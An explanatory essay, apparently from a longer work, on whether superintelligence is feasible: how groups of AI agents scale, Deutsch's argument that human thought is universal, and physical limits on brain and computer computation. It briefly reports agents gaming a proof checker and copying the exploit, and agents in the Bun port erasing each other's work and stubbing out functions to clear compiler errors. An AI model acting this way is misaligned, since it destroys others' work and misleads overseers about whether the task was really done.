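Workers who divide a project have to keep each other informed. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 1,000 workers form 499,500. Human organisations reduce the number of conversations needed by putting layers of managers between workers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI organisations could work with fewer layers, since an AI chief executive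 could in a sense talk to every employee.

AI agents still have Brooks's problem to some degree. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines how computing costs and each agent's efficiency change as more agents work on the same web software. The possible overheads it lists include communication, synchronisation and repeated computation. It recommends giving a team of agents a definite structure rather than using as many agents as possible.

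Copies of one system may also share blind spots. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies all reason in the same way, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single copy. Real copies fall in between, because a language model's output is partly random and operators can give each copy different information. But even a moderate overlap removes most of the benefit. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the estimates of a million copies is about as accurate as averaging two independent estimates.

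Fast communication can spread mistakes and bad habits too. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automated proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others quickly adopted the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no means of stopping the cheating.

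### Measurements of groups of agents

The most systematic measurements come from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, running each model first as a single agent and then as a group of agents. They organised the groups in four ways: the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers together, the agents debated as equals, they reported to a coordinator, or they did both. Across the 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, the agents had the same tools and instructions. A group had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less computation available.

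The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate when a group did the work.

| Task set | One agent | Best group | Worst group reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
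| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all groups was −0.3%, but the result depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied the effects on the business. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent working alone looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. In a group of three, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked materials that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

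Kim and colleagues also found that groups tend to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule is loose. On office tasks, one way of organizing the group did slightly better than a single agent, even though the single agent was well above 45%. Groups gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where the single agent was below that level. The statistical model behind the rule explains only about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it.

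Because they had to coordinate, groups of agents used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to match a single agent's performance. Kim and colleagues report that 41% to 50% of subtasks were done by more than one agent, but elsewhere they define the same measure as the similarity between the agents' outputs, so it is only a rough guide to duplicated work. They also report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. The proportion of failed tasks rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

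These results count against the idea that more agents always help, but they are only weak evidence about a population of millions. The groups had at most four agents. The experiment also tested whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computing power among agents, whereas in the population example each new copy adds computing power. A group that does worse than a single agent with the same computing power might still do better with a thousand times as much.

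### A year's work in eleven days

A software project from May 2026 shows what a larger group can do under good conditions. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. He used up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). After eleven days, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on every platform. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the project took less than one-thirtieth of the calendar time.

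He first spent about three hours with the model on a guide to translating common patterns from Zig into Rust, and then tried the method on three files. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. When the copies had translated all 1,448 files, the program did not run, so they worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and a long list of failed tests.

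About two minutes into the main run, some copies used commands that set aside or erased changes others had made. Sumner banned these commands and divided the copies among four separate working areas. Later, some copies removed compiler errors by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, so he had to change the reviewers' instructions. He spent most of the eleven days reading output and correcting the process.

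The time saved came mainly from running many copies day and night. If 64 copies ran for the whole period, they worked for about 17,000 hours, while three engineers working 1,800 hours each would put in 5,400 in a year. So each copy may well have achieved less per hour than an engineer. The copies' typing speed also mattered little. The finished translation had about a million lines, roughly one per second of the project. At 35 characters a line and one bit per character, the whole group produced about 35 bits per second, only a few times the rate of one fast typist.

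The reviewers caught bugs that the compiler had missed, so copies of one model can find some of each other's mistakes. But 19 known faults got past both the reviewers and the tests, most of them from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, while Rust's similar-looking debug assertion is removed from the released program. One of these assertions contained a step that Bun needed, so the released program skipped that step.

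Few projects are this well suited to a large group of agents. The original program showed what every part of the translation had to do, and the work divided naturally into files. The copies could use more than a million automatic checks to see whether they had succeeded. Willison (2026) calls the test suite a crucial factor because it was written in a third language and could run unchanged on the new version. Nothing had to wait for a physical experiment. The port is therefore little evidence about research in which nobody knows what the right answer looks like. No human team did the same port for comparison, either. The estimate of a year is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which makes the model and has owned Bun since December 2025.

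## Whether superhuman thinking would differ in kind or only in speed and memory

The copies that translated Bun wrote code that a good engineer could have written, so a sceptic can say that a superintelligence would think as people do, only faster and with more memory. Others expect it to have ideas that no person could follow, even with unlimited time.

### Deutsch's universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch gives the best-known argument that superhuman thinking would not differ in kind from ours in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He describes people as universal explainers, who can in principle explain anything that has an explanation. If so, a machine could reach explanations sooner than we do, but it could not reach any that are beyond us. He divides the argument into a claim about hardware and a claim about software in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

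The hardware claim depends on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which rule to use next. To add one to a binary number, for example, the machine starts at the right-hand end and moves left, changing every 1 to 0 until it reaches a 0, which it changes to 1. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

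Turing proved that a single machine of this type can do the work of all the others. It reads a description of another machine's rules from its tape and carries them out one by one. Laptops are universal in this sense, except that their memory is finite. The result covers what a machine can compute, not how long it takes. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer, but with every known general method, the time required grows exponentially with the quantum computer's size.

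Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so a person with enough paper can also run any program. Deutsch concludes that only speed and memory limit the programs a brain can run. He adds that people can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He grants that speed matters for some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a very long list of cities, which nobody could do within the age of the universe.

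### Running a program by hand

Suppose a computer performs 10^15 simple steps a second, and a person works through the same program on paper at ten seconds a step. One second of the computer's work would take the person 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. If all eight billion people alive could share the work perfectly and never slept, they would need about two weeks to do what the computer does in that second. A full day of the computer's work would take them more than 3,000 years.

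A person can do each step, so in that sense the difference is only one of degree, but nobody lives for 300 million years. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant argues that such quantitative limits are effectively qualitative, because they restrict which theories a person can entertain at all. The participant also points out that a truly universal machine has infinite memory and accepts any program, whereas people cannot wipe their brains and load new programs. Innate structures, such as an inborn grammar, might therefore constrain us permanently. Machines are finite too, though their limits may be looser.

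Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second implies a rough lifetime limit of about 25 billion bits, or three gigabytes, for a person who lived eighty years without sleep. If the shortest complete explanation of something were longer than that, no individual could take it all in, even if every line were simple. Deutsch could answer that good explanations are short, as the basic laws of physics are. The explanations people have found so far are short, but people could only have found explanations short enough for them to take in.

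Even with unlimited time, a person could run a program without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with the example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. In the same way, a person could carry out a superintelligent program by hand and produce all its answers without being able to explain any of them. Turing's result therefore supports Deutsch's claim about hardware but leaves open whether people can understand everything such a program would understand.

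### Thoughts that might be closed to people

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that people probably cannot understand everything. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it could never grasp that theory with its ways of forming concepts. Rats cannot grasp some things that monkeys can, and monkeys cannot grasp some things that we can, so he saw no reason to think that we can grasp everything.

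McGinn's main example is the link between the brain and consciousness. We know our experiences by introspection, but we can't learn about neurons that way. To study the brain we use our senses and instruments, which only detect things in space. He thought we couldn't get the concept that connects the two from either source, though the connection is real and a differently built mind might find it obvious. A machine with such a mind would differ from us in kind.

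In the interview with Patel, Deutsch answers a similar view that he attributes to the astronomer Martin Rees. On that view, just as people can understand quantum mechanics and apes cannot, extraterrestrials might understand something that we never will because their brains are better suited to it. Deutsch replies that specialised brain hardware can only be a computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical signals and chemicals. He argues that if someone were born without the part needed for love or mathematical insight, an artificial device could replace it by computing the same signals.

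If this reply is right, closure can be cured, but we may still be subject to it, because someone who needs a new brain part to understand a theory could not understand it before. The person who receives the part might also count as a superintelligence, since the word can cover enhanced people.

Deutsch also replies that anyone who calls a problem insoluble has to explain why. Mathematicians have done so for propositions that cannot be proved or disproved, whereas an unexplained suspicion that a problem is beyond us could be raised about any problem. He adds that even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it as f(x) and study its properties. This is a fair answer to Rees's analogy but a weaker one to McGinn, who gives a specific reason.

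A different objection to McGinn's reason is that people have often formed concepts that neither their senses nor introspection supplied. Nobody can picture a quantum state, for example, but physicists reason about such states with mathematics. McGinn answered that concepts introduced to explain physical observations will themselves be physical, so they will not explain consciousness. Neither side can settle the matter with an example, because anyone who could state a thought that people cannot understand would already have understood it. Deutsch accepts that no experiment could refute his own view either.

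### The comparison with other apes

The comparison with apes is the closest thing to evidence. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human intelligence required better algorithms as well as a larger brain. He reasons that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and evolution can change brain size quickly, so if size were all that mattered, the path from chimpanzees to humans would probably have been much shorter. A fairly small increase in brain size and some changes in design were enough to produce a species that does physics, and a further change of that sort might produce something as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

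Deutsch thinks that this cannot happen again. He tells Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. So by his own account, apes lack the right program rather than special hardware. He holds that the program that creates explanations does not come in degrees. A wolf can run through a forest it has never seen, but only because its genes contain a sophisticated program for doing so. Humans around a campfire can tell a story about the wolf, which Deutsch regards as the same type of activity as explaining.

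Patel objects that a cat sometimes works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, without having seen another cat do it. If cats have some creativity within limits, people might have limits too. Deutsch replies that the program that lets a cat jump onto branches would also work on handles. He may be right about cats, but this does not establish that there are only two levels. Humans are the only known case of moving from one level to the other, and we cannot tell from one case whether a further level exists.

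Patel also asks whether all people can explain what the most intelligent people can. He cites a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy and could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch says that, except in cases of brain damage, the obstacle is culture and motivation, and that such people could learn quantum computing if they acquired the relevant culture. Patel counters that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, and Deutsch answers that some unmeasured cause, such as how adults treated the twins as children, could be responsible. Even if Deutsch is wrong about this and individuals differ greatly in how much they can learn in one lifetime, the human species could still be capable of explaining everything.

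### People with tools

Deutsch's remark that people can use any faster computer resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for calling superintelligence incoherent. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that human power comes mainly from technology. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are in a sense already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology.

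From this they conclude that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. They argue that because people absorb other intelligences into their own by using them as tools, nobody can coherently place human and machine intelligence on the same scale.

The history shows that the same brain can achieve far more with better tools and more knowledge. But how much a tool adds depends on the mind that uses it, and someone still has to invent the tool. Chimpanzees that live among people have many of the same tools within reach, yet they do not build complex machines with them.

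Comparing AI with people who use AI also has a flaw. A person can always let the machine decide, so the pair can do at least as well as the machine alone, however capable the machine is and even if the person contributes nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. A more informative test is to remove the person and see whether the results get worse. If they do not, the machine alone was responsible for them. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing an ASI with experts who have only the technology of 2010. Both comparisons make sense, so the equipment argument does not show that superintelligence is incoherent.

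Narayanan and Kapoor think machines can far exceed people in relatively few real-world tasks. They say that fast calculation and reactions matter little in most areas, and that where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says human ability is limited by computation in chess, by the nature of the task in writing, and by missing knowledge in medical research. His thesis is that most tasks are not like chess. *AI as Normal Technology* places forecasting and persuasion among the tasks where people are already near the limit of what is possible.

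In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the two authors accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they want to limit how much power AI systems get. A reader could therefore agree with that advice and still think that a machine might outperform every organisation of experts.

### Notebooks and working memory

Chollet makes a similar point about memory. In the post that Towell criticises in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet says that the speed, working memory and recall of machines are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". People can store information more reliably in a notebook than in their heads, and they can calculate faster with a calculator. If Chollet is also right that people already learn almost as efficiently as possible, machines can improve on human thinking in little except speed and memory.

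Towell, a programmer writing on his personal blog, replies that a notebook adds storage but does not increase how many items a person can relate to one another at once. He puts that limit at about seven, a figure that goes back to a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, though later researchers have often put it nearer four. Someone can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but still has to think about them a few at a time. Towell concludes that people cannot see a pattern that exists only in all 500 together, even with perfect notes.

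People can detect some patterns that involve far more items than they can hold in working memory. Suppose 500 switches are set at random, except that the number switched on is always even. Any 499 of them show no pattern, because the pattern exists only in the full set. A person can still check for it by going down the list and keeping track of whether the count so far is odd or even, which takes up one item of working memory. A Turing machine also reads one square at a time, yet it can compute anything that any known computer can.

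Towell's argument about discovery is stronger. Someone who already suspects the rule can easily check the switches, but about 10^150 groups of switches might follow such a rule. A clever method can make the search short, but sometimes nobody knows one. A person who can compare only a few things at once will think of fewer rules to test, and a notebook helps little with that.

Experience makes the limit on working memory less severe. Psychologists count working memory in chunks, and a chunk can be large. A beginner at chess sees a dozen separate pieces where a master sees two or three familiar formations. Sotala describes research in which children learned an instrument faster if they already played another. The researchers suggested that this was partly because these children could read music automatically, which left them more attention for the new instrument. But learning to group things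 well takes years and works only for the kinds of patterns a person has practised.

### What protein-structure prediction adds

Towell's main example is AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of units called residues, often several hundred, and their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. Researchers spent decades trying to predict the shape from the order. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Towell argues that it succeeded because it processed the whole network of interacting residues at once, which people cannot do.

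How AlphaFold 2 works supports only part of this. Much of its calculation concerns how pairs of residues relate in space. It repeatedly adjusts its description of each pair using triples, since if residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. A chain of 300 residues has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. A person can easily hold one triple in working memory, but going through all of them once, at ten seconds each, would take about seventeen months without sleep. AlphaFold makes dozens of such passes, with many numbers for each pair.

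So the problem breaks down into small pieces, contrary to what Towell says. People cannot keep millions of pieces consistent, and they did not know the tens of millions of numerical settings that AlphaFold learned from structures already determined in laboratories. Someone who copied its calculation by hand would get the right shape and still could not say why those settings work. In practice, no unaided person could do this task in a lifetime. But this does not support McGinn, because biologists understand what a protein's shape is and can check a prediction by experiment.

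The example does not settle the dispute about tools either. Researchers with supercomputers failed at the problem for decades, which counts against the idea that ordinary tools make up for a narrow working memory. Yet other researchers used computers to build AlphaFold, so Narayanan and Kapoor can count it as a success for people with tools. The test of removing the person is also inconclusive, because AlphaFold makes predictions without human help, but people chose the problem, designed the program and collected the data.

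### Which parts of expert thinking a machine could improve

Sotala approaches the question through the psychology of human experts, whose skill he divides into two parts. The first is pattern recognition, which often lets experts know at once what a situation requires. The second is mental simulation, which they use in unfamiliar situations to work out step by step how the situation came about and what each possible action would lead to.

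One of his examples, from the psychologist Gary Klein, is about a fire officer whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The officer felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In a later interview, he could say that the fire had not reacted to water as expected, and that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire.

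Towell suggests that hunches like this are patterns too complex to pass through conscious thought. This one consisted of three cues, which easily fit into working memory once someone asked about them. Some hunches may be more complex, but if a person cannot explain a judgement at the time, it does not follow that nobody could.

Simulation seems to leave more room for improvement. Klein says people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causal factors and six steps, and suspects that working memory sets this limit. A professor he studied used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. He got much of it right but did not foresee that the government would be more cautious about closing unproductive plants than it had promised. Less skilled experts named only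 two factors and relied mostly on their political views.

Computer models already handle thousands of variables. Sotala suggests that an AI system could combine many such models into one simulation, follow several lines of enquiry at once, and correct the explicit model whenever a prediction failed. In the Polish case, it could add the government's caution as a fourth factor. But the professor did well with only three factors, and most of the skill was in choosing them. A simulation with ten thousand badly chosen variables might do worse.

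Sotala points out that human working memory is not like a computer's memory chips, and that adding chips to a simulated brain would not let it hold more in mind. Differences in working memory between people may partly reflect how well they separate relevant information from irrelevant, which could depend on how the brain's networks are organised. This complicates Deutsch's claim that people differ from any possible machine only in speed and memory, because a larger working memory may require a differently designed mind rather than simply adding storage.

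Pattern recognition can improve as well. Chess students learn by guessing a grandmaster's next move, comparing it with the move actually played and working out what they missed. This is tiring, so they can only do it for a limited time. Sotala notes that a machine with enough computing power could study everything it observes in this way. It would still need to find out whether its guesses were right, and a larger working memory would not tell it that. Weather forecasters become skilled because they get quick, clear feedback, while intelligence analysts often never learn whether they judged correctly.

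## Physical limits on brains and computers

A simulation with thousands of variables takes far more computation than a professor's three-factor model of Poland. Engineers can add computing power to a machine, within physical and financial limits, but people cannot add it to their brains. How far computers can surpass brains this way depends on what limits brains and whether the same limits apply to computers.

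### What limits the brain

Most estimates of the human brain's power use fall between 10 and 20 watts, according to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day. Weight for weight, it uses more than twenty times as much energy as muscle. A larger or more active brain would have required our ancestors to find more food, which was often scarce.

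Brains are also slow. A neuron signals by firing, which sends a brief electrical spike along its axon, the long fibre that connects it to other cells. Most neurons can fire no more than a few hundred times a second, and on average they fire far less often. A computer chip goes through billions of steps a second. The fastest axons carry spikes at roughly 100 metres per second, while thin axons without insulation carry them at only about one. Thicker axons are faster, but in uninsulated axons the speed rises only with the square root of the diameter. Doubling the speed therefore takes four times the diameter and sixteen times the volume.

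That volume has to fit inside a skull. In 2000 the neuroscientists Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared mammals with brains of very different sizes. They found that white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance axons, increases faster than the grey matter it connects as brains get larger. By their formula, a brain with twice as much grey matter has about 2.3 times as much white matter. A baby's head also has to pass through the mother's pelvis, although much of the brain's growth comes after birth.

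These limits come from food, slow cells and the shape of the body, not from a general law about thinking. Computers don't share them, but they have physical limits of their own. Comparing a computer with a brain requires an estimate of how much the brain computes.

### How much the brain computes

Carlsmith measured computation in floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. His main estimate starts from synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a spike about 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. He assumed that a computer would need between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce what matters about each spike arriving at a synapse, including learning, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

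He thinks 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He calls his figures back-of-the-envelope calculations and stresses that he is not a neuroscientist.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much detail a computer can leave out. If it had to update every synapse a thousand times a second, rather than only when a spike arrives, the estimate would start at 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second. One artificial network that imitates a single neuron in detail needs about 10^10 operations per second. If each of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons needed as much, the total would be 10^21. Researchers cannot yet settle the question by experiment, because they can record only a small share of a brain's neurons at once. Biologists have had a wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but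 when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations.

As a check, Carlsmith estimated the brain's computation from image recognition. A program that labels photographs about as accurately as people do on a standard test needs about 10^10 operations per second to label ten pictures a second. He supposed that this task takes about 1% of the brain's visual cortex, and that matching human vision fully would take a hundred times more computation. These assumptions put the whole brain at 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. This agrees with his main range, but he admits that he made up both assumptions, so the agreement is weak evidence.

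These are estimates of what would be sufficient, and the minimum needed could be much lower. A person multiplying two long numbers in their head uses a great many neural spikes for what a computer does in one operation. Evolution did not shape the brain for arithmetic, and it may not have shaped it for physics or programming either.

### Limits on any machine

Genewein and colleagues name several physical limits that would apply even to a superintelligence, but give no figures for them. In the table, k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is temperature in kelvin. The other symbols are m for mass, E for energy, R for radius, d for distance, c for the speed of light, h for Planck's constant, and ħ for h divided by 2π.

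| Limit | What it restricts | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | Least energy to erase one bit | kT ln 2 | 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature |
| Bremermann's limit | Bits processed per second by a given mass | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10^50 for 1 kg |
| Lloyd's limit | Operations per second with a given energy | 2E/πħ | 5 × 10^50 for 1 kg |
| Bekenstein bound | Bits inside a sphere | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10^42 for 1 kg in one litre |
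| Speed of light | Least delay between two parts | d/c | 3.3 microseconds across 1 km |

Hans Bremermann derived his limit in the 1960s by combining Einstein's relation between mass and energy with quantum mechanics. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd made a similar calculation for a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". He used the Margolus-Levitin theorem, which gives the minimum time a system with a given energy needs to flip a bit. Lloyd's result is exactly four times Bremermann's because they counted computation differently.

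Lloyd's hypothetical laptop could store about 10^31 bits. This is far below the Bekenstein bound, which applies to any contents and which only a black hole reaches. The device could not be used like an ordinary laptop, because it converts its whole mass into energy. Carlsmith quotes Lloyd as saying that its memory "looks like a thermonuclear explosion".

Real computers come nowhere near this speed. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, note that an electronic logic gate moves millions of electrons each time it works. By their formula, one joule in the working parts of a computer would permit 6 × 10^33 operations per second. The computer would not have to use up that joule, because the theorem concerns how much energy must be present, whereas Landauer's limit concerns how much the computer gives off as heat.

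The speed of light matters much sooner. Light travels 10 centimetres in one cycle of a 3-gigahertz chip. A signal therefore takes at least 10,000 cycles to cross a data centre one kilometre wide, so distant parts have to work independently for long stretches. Signals in a brain are much slower, however. The fastest axons need about 1.5 milliseconds to carry a signal across a head. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does.

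The largest of these numbers have little bearing on what a machine could achieve. Lloyd's laptop exceeds Carlsmith's central figure for the brain by a factor of more than 10^35, and no engineer has a plan for reaching even a tiny fraction of the laptop's capacity. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to infer from such limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. The limits do guarantee that growth must eventually end. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a model of explosive growth in AI may describe most of the rise well and fail only near an upper limit, which could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

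### Working out the Landauer limit

The Landauer limit is the most useful of the five, because a data centre's electricity bill depends directly on how much heat its chips give off. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer cannot erase information without releasing heat into its surroundings. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Addition loses information if only the result is kept, because a 7 could have come from 3 and 4 or from 2 and 5.

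At body temperature (310 kelvin), the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain that used all of its 20 watts to erase bits could therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation is 10^15 operations per second. This estimate counts operations rather than bit erasures, so dividing the first number by the second does not show that physics leaves room for a seven-million-fold improvement.

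Carlsmith cites an estimate that multiplying two 8-bit numbers with the best standard digital design erases about 512 bits. Even using the minimum possible energy per erased bit, a computer of this type could do only about 10^19 multiplications per second on 20 watts. That is 10,000 times his central estimate for the brain, but only 100 times his high estimate.

The brain may also work in a way that does not resemble arithmetic. Carlsmith compares estimating its computation to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in an old one, which fails if the old bridge is made of steel. Estimates also depend on what one counts as an operation. Reilly and Lloyd count every chemical bond that forms or breaks in a person's body, and arrive at 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second, about as many as they attribute to all the world's electronic computers.

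A computer also does not have to erase anything at each step. If it adds two numbers and keeps one of them along with the sum, it can recover the other, so it has lost no information and the Landauer limit does not apply. In the 1970s Charles Bennett, also at IBM, worked out how to run any computation reversibly with a modest amount of extra memory. However, Reilly and Lloyd stress that every real machine makes errors, and that correcting them means erasing bits. By their formula, a reversible computer that makes one error in a billion steps would have to erase one bit for roughly every 30 million operations. In principle, it could still do far more computation with each watt than the Landauer limit seems to allow.

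Nobody has built a useful machine of this type. The engineer Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, told an interviewer that building one would take devices so precise that today's best would look as crude as chiselled stone tablets.

Conventional chips will stop improving well short of the Landauer limit. In 2020 they used 100,000 to a million times the Landauer energy for each bit they erased, and a forecast that Carlsmith cites had them levelling off at 1,000 to 100,000 times. That would reduce the 10^19 multiplications above to between 10^14 and 10^16 per second on 20 watts, a range that includes the brain's estimated performance. The final generation of ordinary chips might therefore do about as much computation per watt as a brain.

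### Whether the brain is already near the limit

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know*, a 2022 LessWrong essay, that the brain is close to the best possible conventional computer, meaning one that erases bits as it runs, for its size, power and temperature. If he is right, a machine cannot become superintelligent on a laptop's battery just by arranging the same sort of parts better.

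His argument starts with reliability, which the Landauer limit ignores. Random heat motion can flip a stored bit, and the chance falls as the energy holding the bit in place rises. At one electronvolt, over fifty times the Landauer energy, the chance is about one in 10^16. A synapse also adjusts the strength of a signal, which is closer to multiplying two numbers than to flipping a bit, and it does so with particles that arrive at random. To distinguish 256 levels (8 bits) in that noise, it needs about 256², or 65,000, particles. At one electronvolt each, they use about 10^−14 joules.

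By Carlsmith's figures, the brain uses between 2 × 10^−14 and 2 × 10^−12 joules for each spike that reaches a synapse. On these assumptions, that is 2 to 200 times the minimum energy possible. But if 5 bits of precision are enough, only about 1,000 particles are needed, and the brain uses 120 to 12,000 times the minimum. Neuroscientists do not know how precise synapses have to be, so this reasoning cannot establish that the brain is near the limit.

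Cannell also argues that moving signals takes a great deal of energy, in wires as well as in axons, and that no logic gate can avoid this. *The Brain Is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil, disputes his conclusion. The objection is sound to the extent that Cannell's figures describe particular ways of carrying a signal. No known law sets a minimum energy for moving a bit one metre. Light in a good optical fibre travels about 15 kilometres before it loses half its strength, although converting electrical signals to light and back uses energy at both ends.

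Biology shows that matter can compute with less energy than neurons use. Carlsmith cites a study by Kempes and colleagues, who found that when cells build proteins from genetic instructions, they use only about ten times the Landauer energy for each step. Cells do this slowly and do little else with the information, so engineers could not simply copy the process into a thinking machine. Cannell's case holds for the types of hardware people now know how to build, but it is weaker as a claim about physics.

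### Efficiency and total power

Even if no machine ever becomes more energy-efficient than a brain, machines can use far more power. A brain, however efficient, is limited to the energy one person gets from food. *Largest AI Data Centers Ranked by Power Capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, enough to power about 47 million brains at 20 watts each.

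In *The Energy Challenges of Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue that a superintelligence would probably need orders of magnitude more energy than a highly industrialised country has available. They point out that computers are far less energy-efficient than brains, and add that a superintelligence would have to surpass a large population, because human achievements come from many people working together.

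Whether this follows depends almost entirely on how much computing it takes to match one brain. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations per second at low precision. It draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The next table shows how much power such chips would need to match one brain and to match 100,000 brains. Meeting the low end of the DeepMind definition would take 100,000 experts working for a year.

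| Operations per second for one brain | Power for one | Power for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 14 watts | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10^15 | 1.4 kilowatts | 140 megawatts |
| 10^17 | 140 kilowatts | 14 gigawatts |
| 10^21 | 1.4 gigawatts | 140 terawatts |

At Carlsmith's central estimate, Colossus 2 has several times the power this would take. At the top of his main range, it would take about fifteen such data centres. These would be enormously expensive, but the United States has more than enough electricity to run them. Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion is correct for the last row, where the machine would need about seven times as much energy as all of humanity uses. Something like that row would apply if a computer had to imitate every neuron in fine detail, but it only has to do what the brain does, and it can do that in a different way.

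The table favours the machine, because it assumes that the chips are always busy and that the right software exists. It also uses a chip that is now four years old. Stiefel and Coggan limit their conclusion to current computer architectures, and suggest that hardware modelled on biology could avoid the problem.

### Moving data and the future of chips

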